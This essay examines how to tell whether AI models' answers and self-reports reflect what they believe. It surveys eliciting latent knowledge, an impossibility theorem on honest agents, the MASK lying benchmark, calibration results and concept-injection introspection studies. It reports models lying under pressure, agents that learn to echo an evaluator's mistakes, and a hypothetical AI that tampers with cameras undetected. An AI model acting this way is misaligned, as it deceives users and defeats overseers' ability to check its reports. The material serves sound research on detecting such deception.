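An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if the speaker believes it. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who decides whether a player is offside by relying on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen wrongly report an offside and the referee repeats it, the call is honest but not truthful, although nobody in the referee's position could have done better.

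They also imagine a referee whose linesmen are always right, but who is convinced that somebody has bribed them. When the linesmen report that a player is onside, the referee disbelieves them and rules the goal offside. That call is also honest but untruthful, although this time the referee had all the information needed to get it right.

A call can also be truthful without being honest. Suppose a referee believes a player is onside but rules offside as a favour to the home team, and the call turns out to be correct. Anyone who only checked the call against the video would credit the referee with knowing that the player was offside, when the referee believed the opposite.

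Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the agent's best guess. If *Y* is what the question is about and *o* is what the agent has observed, the answer *y* is honest when

Pr_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr_A(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*) for every alternative *ŷ*,

where Pr_A is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. This is weaker than it may sound. A weather agent that gives sunshine a probability of 40%, rain 35% and fog 25% is honest if it answers "sunny", although it thinks the weather is probably something else. An interpreter who wants to attribute belief also has to ask how sure the agent is.

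Rewarding true answers can encourage honest ones. If officials check every call against a perfect video and pay the referee a bonus for each correct one, the referee does best by always making the call that seems most likely to be right. Developers could train an AI in the same way if they could check its answers that reliably.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Developers can't check everything a capable system knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the resulting problem with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might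 replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look perfect.

To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account. It therefore seems to know that the diamond has gone, but this knowledge is latent, meaning that people can't see it in the footage. They would like to be able to ask whether the diamond is still there. To make this possible, they could add a "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions, and train it on cases where people are sure what happened, such as clumsy attempts at tampering. Two very different reporters would get all of these cases right:

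- A *direct translator* works out what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond and puts that into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as the answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator disagree only about tampering that people can't detect. In those cases, the direct translator answers that the diamond has gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator does better than the direct translator because it copies their mistakes.

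One possible remedy is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses. The operator exploits number 9, and an observer thinks to check only 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates this observer now gets the case wrong, but one that simulates a more diligent person, who checks all 100, gets it right. That reporter would still miss tampering that no person could understand.

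In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center says the core difficulty is learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. The predictor might represent what is at every point in space, with nothing that corresponds directly to "in the vault". A direct translator would have to find the diamond among those points and work out whether a person would call that place "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country".

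Christiano and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a clear failure of honesty only if the model understood the question, the answer was unambiguously wrong, and the model knew better. They thought a model was most likely to know better when it correctly predicted the visible consequences of an event but denied that the event had happened. The dispatcher could look for this too. An agent that says North Bridge is open, but predicts that any van sent there will have to turn round, probably knows better.

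### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues formalized this problem using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose nodes represent facts about the world, an agent's decisions, or the score the agent receives in training. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides. In their main example, an agent answers questions about the weather from a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements, which have arrows into the agent's decision. Sunshine itself has no such arrow, so it is latent for the agent, which can only infer it.

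A fact can be latent for one party and observable for another. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet was latent for all of them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. For training, the relevant party is the developers, because they can't base rewards directly on facts they don't observe. An AI may also be better than people at inferring facts from the same data. For example, a drone's operator might receive the same laser measurements as the drone but be unable to interpret them.

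The theorems concern "robustly capable" agents, which make the best possible decision however their environment changes. For example, such an agent might be trained with rewards for being right about the weather itself. If it learns that the weather station's wind gauge has jammed, it stops repeating the reading of "no wind" and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which an agent's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. In suitable environments, if the agent's observations determine the answer, its best guess is always correct above some level of capability. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's result that sufficiently capable agents learn accurate causal models, and it has the same restrictions. The theorem doesn't apply to the referee with fallible linesmen, whose information doesn't determine the answer, or to the suspicious referee,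 whose model of the linesmen is wrong.

The other two theorems add an evaluator, which could be a person or a program. The agent scores 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. An "evaluation simulator" is an agent that always gives the answer its evaluator would believe.

By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will be an evaluation simulator, and therefore dishonest.

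**Theorem 5.2**, the impossibility result, applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

Friedl and colleagues' example is an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code, all of them correctly. After training, the agent meets code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find:

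| Code | The truth | Engineer's judgement | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works (in training) | correct | correct | "correct" | "correct" |
| Obvious bug (in training) | incorrect | incorrect | "incorrect" | "incorrect" |
| Subtle bug (after training) | incorrect | correct | "incorrect" | "correct" |

Both agents match all 1,000 labels, so the engineer's feedback gives no reason to prefer the honest one, as in Theorem 5.2. Suppose instead 20 of the 1,000 pieces contain a kind of bug that this engineer always misses. The honest agent then matches 980 labels and the simulator still matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator, as in Theorem 5.1. If the 20 wrong labels were random slips, an agent couldn't predict them, and honest answers would still be the best policy.

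"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, because Theorem 5.2 shows only that training might produce a simulator, not that it will or how often. The theorem does not rule out a training method that reliably favours honest agents, although Christiano and colleagues had already found counterexamples to several ways of favouring them.

The result also doesn't cover training that uses the model's internals. Developers could reward an agent for answers that agree with what a decoder finds in its activations, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research along these lines. But the difficulty may partly return, since an agent could learn to exploit the decoder's predictable mistakes.

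The result also doesn't cover agents whose concepts differ from ours. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. A delivery agent might represent only how long each kind of vehicle would take to cross the bridge, with no variable for whether it is closed. If the city has closed the bridge to everything except ambulances, it isn't obvious whether the agent's honest answer to "Is the bridge closed?" would be yes or no.

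An agent's record on questions the dispatcher can check is good evidence that it will answer similar questions correctly, but much weaker evidence of what it will say when nobody can check the answer and the dispatcher would believe a wrong one.

### The MASK benchmark

Researchers can also test honesty directly by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *The MASK Benchmark*. They defined lying as stating something one doesn't believe, intending someone else to accept it as true. They took a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing encourages it to deceive.

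Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact that people can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A typical test has three steps:

1. The model receives a realistic request that gives it a reason to state a falsehood, for instance in a press statement.
2. The researchers ask it about the same fact neutrally, three times. If the fact is a yes-or-no matter, they also ask two indirect questions.
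3. Another language model works out which version of the fact each answer supports. If the neutral answers agree with one another and the answer under pressure contradicts them, the model has lied.

They recorded evasive answers and inconsistent beliefs separately. They also calculated accuracy by comparing the model's belief with the truth, which keeps ignorance apart from dishonesty. These are some of the results, as percentages of examples:

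| Model | Lied | Openly honest | Lied at least once in ten attempts | Had an accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0 | 14.2 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5 | 21.8 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6 | 47.6 | 42.1 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1 | 13.9 | 35.8 | 23.0 |

No model was openly honest in even half of the examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). Part of the second correlation arises because the benchmark counts a lie only when a model contradicts a consistent belief, and the smallest models often have none. This helps explain why Llama 3.2 1B lied so rarely. When Ren and colleagues left out examples where a model had no belief, the negative correlation weakened, and on the stricter test of ten attempts it disappeared. The claim that larger models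 are no more honest than smaller ones is therefore better supported than the claim that they are less honest.

The researchers checked their method by labelling 150 examples by hand, and their verdicts agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. After GPT-4o answered, they also tried to remove the pressure and asked it whether what it had said was true. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the clear cases.

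### Why a false answer is hard to classify

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model that says something false may not be trying to deceive anyone, even if it got the same thing right in another conversation. They looked for clear examples of strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something, and found that most candidates had other explanations.

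A false answer may be a trained reflex. A dog might whine at the door as though it needs the toilet, then go out and play. The owner has formed a false belief, but the dog may only have learned that whining gets the door open. One test is whether the dog tries something else when the owner is plainly sceptical. A language model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably like the dog. A poker player's bluff is different because it depends on what the player thinks the opponent will believe.

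The model may also be playing a role. In one of MASK's examples, the model's instructions cast it as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a security incident, the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady gaze. MASK would count this as a lie, although an author who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader.

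Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to meet such instructions in real use. The larger, newer models judged most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than instructions from real applications. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often suggested an AI safety researcher. The researchers acknowledge that asking about realism may draw a model's attention to the artificiality, so it is unclear whether the models recognised the prompts as artificial before they were asked. GPT-4o's later admissions don't rule out that it was playing a part, because a model doing so would also say, once out of character, that its earlier statement was false.

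The prompt may have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini instructions stating that it was Qwen, a model from another company. When they told Gemini it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always dropped a persona from MASK, but it was very hard to get it to stop claiming to be Qwen. If the instructions instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", it readily identified itself as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

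That conclusion is plausible but not certain. If a model treats its instructions as binding, it has a reason to keep up an identity they state as fact, but no such reason if they tell it to pretend. Smith and colleagues rejected this explanation, partly because Gemini also gave up implausible identities easily. The experiment does show that an interpreter can't assume a belief survives a change of prompt. MASK depends on that assumption because it measures beliefs in one conversation and lies in another. To protect the assumption, it excludes prompts that offer new evidence about the fact in question.

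Smith and colleagues also disagreed with many of MASK's verdicts on individual answers. In one example, a visitor asks a church's AI assistant whether the staff know of any rodents in the building. The model answered yes, then invented reassuring details about where the rodents were and how the church was dealing with them. MASK marked the answer as honest because it was right about the one fact being tested. This matters less for comparing how often different models lie, which was the benchmark's main purpose, than for deciding whether a particular answer was a lie.

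These difficulties are worst for systems that only talk. When a chatbot says one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another, it may be unclear which statement, if either, expresses its belief. An agent that also acts gives the interpreter more evidence. If the delivery agent tells customers that North Bridge is open but never sends a van there, the dispatcher has a reason to doubt its answer.

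### Asking again and asking differently

Asking the same question repeatedly shows how stable the answer is and can expose occasional lies. A model that lies in 5% of its replies to a question will lie at least once in ten replies about 40% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

GPT-4o's results on MASK show that whether a model lies can depend heavily on the question. If it had a 44.5% chance of lying on each attempt in every example, ten attempts would have produced at least one lie in more than 99% of examples, but they did so in only 63%. It never lied in over a third of the examples, and it must have lied most of the time in many of the others. An interpreter shouldn't expect a model's average rate of lying to apply to a particular question.

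Repeating a question doesn't rule out an error that recurs every time. An agent with only a toll rule could answer "closed" in all ten attempts. The dispatcher would learn more from questions that agents with different beliefs would answer differently, such as "When did it close?" or "Would it be quicker to pay the toll and drive across?" An agent that has read the notice should be able to give Monday's date, whereas one with only a toll rule would have to invent a date or admit that it doesn't know.

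Leading questions can reveal whether the agent is matching the dispatcher's expectations. The dispatcher could ask one copy of the agent, "North Bridge is still closed, isn't it?" and another, "North Bridge has reopened, hasn't it?" If both copies say yes, neither answer is good evidence of what the agent believes. An operator who can restart the agent from a saved state, as a knowledge extractor does, can ensure that the copies differ only in the question they are asked.

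Smith and colleagues think that questioning a model is often enough to establish what it believes, provided its answers stay consistent when the wording changes. The exceptions are models that are keeping up a lie or deliberately underperforming, since they may also lie in reply to follow-up questions. Asking for honesty helps only somewhat. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest and truthful, the honesty score of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, rose by about 12 points, but the model still lied in some cases.

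### Stated confidence

The dispatcher can also ask the agent how sure it is. The answer separates a settled view from a guess only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average of

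(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability of being right, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it really believes. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367. Reasoning for longer seemed to help. GPT-5 scored 0.141 on its lowest setting and about 0.12 on the two higher ones. But the Brier score depends on knowledge as well as calibration, so a model can improve its score just by getting more answers right.

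The models had no way of finding out the answers to some of the questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They tended to state 25% for these, though many guessed right considerably more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that stated probabilities may partly reflect the wording of the prompt, which gave 25% as the figure for a random guess. Stating 25% may then be closer to following an instruction than to reporting a belief.

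Small models' stated confidence is often a very poor guide to whether they are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9 billion weights report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that answered only 16–29% of a set of ten-option questions correctly stated confidence 60–78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Their stated confidence was also 25–60 points higher than the probabilities they assigned to their answers while producing them, so an interpreter who could see those probabilities would have been much less misled.

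Calibration varies widely among larger models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 12 or 13 percentage points for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, while other models were usually off by 70–90 points. Claude Opus 4.5 got only 41% of the answers right, so a model can be fairly good at judging its answers without being good at the task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol typically stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other material.

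Models can be much less accurate when they predict whether they will succeed at very hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. On average, it put its chance of resolving a conjecture at 62%, but it resolved only 10% of them. Its Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the roughly 0.09 it would have scored by answering 10% every time. It still tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it went on to resolve, so a mathematician could have used its estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many it would solve.

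A model may also have better information about its own accuracy than it reports. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models whose activations contained a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer was right. The direction in the activations that controlled their stated confidence was almost at right angles to this estimate, so the two were nearly unrelated. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. An interpreter who relied on these models' original stated confidence would often have mistaken a guess for a settled belief.

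Good calibration doesn't show what a belief is based on. An agent could be perfectly calibrated just by knowing what proportion of the bridges on its avoid list are closed, without receiving news of Monday's closure.

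## The agent as interpreter of itself

A dispatcher who asks the agent *why* it avoids North Bridge is treating it as an inside interpreter. The agent may not have the best evidence about itself, even though its notes and activations are its own. People have no special insight into the state of their own livers, and an agent may have none into its activations. It might explain the detour by reading its notes and making the same guess anyone else would.

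A system has *privileged access* to a fact about its own state if it can report that fact better than an observer who has seen the same inputs and outputs. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can usually feel in themselves but their friends have to infer from what they say and do. To test an agent for privileged access, researchers therefore need to compare its reports with an outsider's. If a second model can explain the detour just as accurately from the agent's notes and routes, the dispatcher gains nothing by asking the agent.

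### How people explain their own choices

People often explain their behaviour wrongly without realising it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

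Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices, and that they explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it. In some studies, people who had only read a description of the experiment gave much the same explanations as the participants. Inventing an explanation while sincerely believing it is called confabulation. It differs from lying because the speaker isn't trying to deceive anyone. A confabulated reason can be correct if the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

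Other psychologists thought this too pessimistic. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, contrasts Nisbett and Wilson with Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they do a task. Both views could be partly right, since knowing what you are thinking is different from knowing what caused the thought.

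### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. For example, they gave a model a list of animals and asked what the second letter of its answer would be if it were asked to continue the list. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. In a separate conversation, they asked it to continue the list and compared its answer with the prediction.

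Researchers trained Llama 70B on thousands of questions about its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same facts about Llama. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When the researchers reversed the roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. General ability therefore doesn't explain why each model predicted itself better, and giving the other model more training examples didn't remove the advantage.

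A model that correctly predicts its own behaviour could be relying on memorised facts about itself. To test this, researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

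Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally compute "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models couldn't predict features of longer answers, such as whether a film review they wrote would be favourable. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

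An agent that simulated itself would learn what it is going to do, but not necessarily why. The delivery agent could correctly predict that it will avoid North Bridge tomorrow without knowing whether the city's notice or the toll rule is the reason.

### Comparing a model with its near-copies

A model may also predict itself well only because it resembles itself. Your identical twin might guess your answers better than a stranger would, without being able to read your mind. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models with nearly identical ones, such as two versions of one model whose training began from different random numbers.

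Song and colleagues gave 21 open models pairs of sentences in which only one sentence was grammatical. For each pair, they measured how much more probable the model made one sentence than the other, and how strongly it preferred that sentence when asked which was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a near-copy. They found no such advantage. The correlations were weak, never exceeding 0.25 even within a single model. They got the same result when they asked which of two words was a better continuation of a text, including texts of nonsense or random words, where there was no right answer for the models to agree on.

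The models did well on the grammar questions, so they had some knowledge of English. But their answers were not reports of the probabilities they use when writing. Song and colleagues point out that Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behaviour and did not control for how similar the models were. Training may teach a model to use information about itself that it would otherwise ignore, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

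Similar doubts apply when a model reports something simpler, its *temperature*, which is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a lightweight definition, on which a model introspects if it correctly reports an internal state and that state helps to cause the report. A model that writes a wild sentence and concludes that its temperature must be high could qualify. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that another model could draw the same conclusion from the same sentence. In its experiments, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance. A model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reports a high temperature whatever the setting, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave the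 reasons an onlooker would have given.

### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found a way to give a model a state that an observer can't infer from its input. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations as it was about to answer "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference, *v*, represents the concept of bread. During a later conversation, Lindsey added it to the activations *h* at one layer:

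*h′* = *h* + α*v*,

where α sets the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

Injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to talk about bread, so a model that begins "I am thinking about" may finish with "bread" without detecting anything unusual. To exclude such cases, Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought *before* naming the concept, and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, did this in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, the released Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

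Most trials still failed. After an injection of "ocean", a model once denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even in successful trials, models often described how the thought felt, and Lindsey could not check those descriptions.

Another experiment caused a model to confabulate. Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in "bread" as its reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey injected "bread" into its activations while it read the original sentence, it more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting an unrelated word did not have the same effect. The model seems to have used its earlier activations to judge whether it had intended the word, which is some evidence that it had access to them. It had no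 such access to the reason it thought of the word, which was that Lindsey had injected it.

### Noticing a change without identifying it

Noticing an injection and naming the concept may be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts, injecting each one at various layers and strengths. These are the main results, leaving out incoherent replies:

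| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection (best layer) | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept (best layer) | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Qwen raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but 30 trials are not many. If its true false-alarm rate were 5%, it would still have about a one in five chance of raising none.

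Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. If the models could partly sense the concept, wrong guesses should be related to it. Instead, the models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things, above all apples. Three further experiments support the argument:

- Before asking the question, the researchers made the model appear to have said the injected word, for instance "Bread." instead of "Ok." This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, but detection by at most 11.4.
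- In Qwen, they stopped the injection just before the model replied. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at a later layer.
- Qwen's wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into its reply. Correct names often came later, after an average of about 43 words at one layer.

On this account, a model usually names the right concept only because the injection keeps pushing it towards that word while it writes.

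The detection results need some caution too, because injections also made Qwen agree to absurd suggestions. At one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection into *another* model about as often as one into itself. Lederman and Mahowald based part of their case on layers where this happened less. At those layers, Qwen reported injections into itself more often than it agreed to any of these other suggestions.

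An earlier version of their paper concluded that the models had direct access to their states rather than inferring them. The researchers lost confidence in this after finding that a longer prompt reduced detection even when the question was about the model itself. The contrast they had relied on might therefore have come from prompt length.

### How Gemma 3 detects an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how detection works inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers identified "features", patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of input. Some, which they called gates, promote the answer "No" by default. Very many others, called evidence carriers, each respond to injections in certain directions. An injection activates evidence carriers, which suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "Yes".

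To test this account, the researchers injected concepts and reset the leading gates to their normal activity. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. To measure naming separately, they began the model's reply for it with a claim that it had detected a thought. Resetting the gates then reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This is more direct evidence than Lederman and Mahowald's that detection and naming depend on largely separate mechanisms.

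The ability seems to come from later training. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In tests on another model, OLMo, the improvement came from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training on good answers alone did not produce it.

Later training can also hide the ability. Models often learn to deny having thoughts, so the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests. Detection of weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a trained vector to the model's activations instead raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without causing false alarms.

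On these figures, the unmodified model's denials are poor evidence that nothing was injected. Suppose half the trials contain a weak injection. The unmodified model misses 89.2% of them, so a "no" lowers the chance that there was an injection only from 50% to 47%. A "yes" from the modified model raises the chance to about 90%. An interpreter who believed the unmodified model's denials would seriously underestimate what it can detect.

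Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in models that denied noticing an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without one, but later layers suppressed it.

### What to credit a self-report with

Suppose an engineer strengthens the representation of "closed" in the delivery agent's activations, and the agent starts avoiding North Bridge. When the dispatcher asks about the change, the agent replies, "Something about my route planning is unusual. The city must have closed the bridge." The first sentence could express knowledge if the agent reliably reports something unusual when its planning has changed and rarely does so otherwise. The second may only be the most plausible explanation available to the agent.

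Nobody would mistake the answer "apple" for a well-founded report when the injected concept was "volcanoes". A guess that the bridge is closed is much harder to recognise as a guess, because closures are a common reason for detours. If the guess was right, even checking the bridge wouldn't reveal that it was a guess, and asking "What made you think so?" might only produce another one.

Models can also fail to report states that affect their behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected states representing pain into a model's activations. The states changed the model's behaviour, a decoder could still detect them where the model was forming its answer, and the model could be trained to name them without error. Without that training, it almost never reported them more often than in matched control trials, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points. The lack of a report was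 therefore no evidence that the state was absent.

### Whether this is introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that injection experiments test for privileged access, because the injected concept appears nowhere in the model's input. They argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires the model to represent something *about* its own state, for example that someone has altered one of its representations. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded some size might be right every time, but few people would say it was introspecting.

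Singh and colleagues also tested what the models were responding to when they reported an injection. In some trials, the researchers injected nothing and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had seemed able to detect injections, often reported one in these trials too. When the researchers added an answer option for a change made through the text, Llama still chose "injection" disproportionately often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers conclude that the models may be sensitive to anything irregular. They don't claim that models can't introspect, and they think training could probably teach models to distinguish injections from changes made through the text.

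Lederman and Mahowald are willing to call it introspection. They compare it with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who really do detect that something is unusual but invent an explanation for it. The Gemma researchers also think the ability is more than a shallow trick, because many directions in the activations contribute to it and no single one accounts for it. But they admit that it is hard to distinguish genuine introspection from a simulation of it, or even to define the difference. Lindsey's definition requires a model to represent its own state, but Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence that models do so.

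One objection to all these experiments is that nobody injects concepts into a model during ordinary use. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) partly answers this by finding that the components that detect anomalies also help models report signals that arise naturally in their activations. Its results don't show whether models have privileged access without special training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, finds that models can have privileged access on certain tasks in favourable conditions, but not reliably or in general.

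When we attribute knowledge to a model, which proposition we attribute matters more than whether we call this introspection. McCarthy's rule was to credit a machine only with the beliefs that every good account of it shares. Both sides can accept that some models register, at least sometimes, that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues' results are a reason not to add that the models know someone has altered their activations.

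According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), injection studies have rarely compared a model's reports with those of an independent observer who sees the same output. The dispatcher could make this comparison for the delivery agent. An operator would run the agent several times with either the city's notice or the toll rule in its context, along with a decoy note that makes the other reason look just as likely. The agent and a second model would then each say which reason caused the detour. If the second model were right as often as the agent, the dispatcher would have no reason to treat the agent's explanation as inside information.

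## Correct answers reached for unseen reasons

An agent can give a true answer, and believe it, without knowing that it is true. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) describes a man called Smith who has applied for a job. The company's president has assured Smith that another applicant, Jones, will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His conclusion is true and he has good reason to believe it, but he doesn't know it, because he inferred it from the false belief that Jones would get the job.

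The delivery agent could be in the same position. Suppose it inherits a list of 20 bridges to avoid, including North Bridge, and learns that the other 19 are closed. It concludes that North Bridge is listed because it is closed too, and tells the dispatcher this. An operator actually added North Bridge because of its toll, but the city happened to close it on Monday. The agent's answer that the bridge is closed meets the three textbook conditions for knowledge, because it is true, the agent believes it, and the agent has decent evidence for it. Yet the agent never received news of the closure and would have given the same answer on Sunday, when the bridge was still open. If the agent had no evidence about the other bridges and produced "closed" as a plausible excuse for the rule, as people do when they confabulate, it would also lack justification.

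### Sensitivity and safety

Philosophers have proposed further conditions to exclude such cases. One is that the belief be *sensitive*, meaning that the agent would not believe *p* if *p* were false. Robert Nozick popularised this condition in 1981. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) states it in terms of possible worlds, or ways things could have been: in the nearest worlds where *p* is false, the agent doesn't believe *p*. It also bases its proposal for explaining automated decisions on a related idea.

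A belief is *safe* if the agent could not easily have held it falsely. *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) credits Ernest Sosa with introducing this condition in 1999. Its version requires *p* to be true in all the closest possible worlds where the agent believes *p*.

The agent with the inherited list fails both. If the city had left the bridge open, the agent would still have called it closed. And the city could easily have put off the work for a week, in which case the agent would have been wrong.

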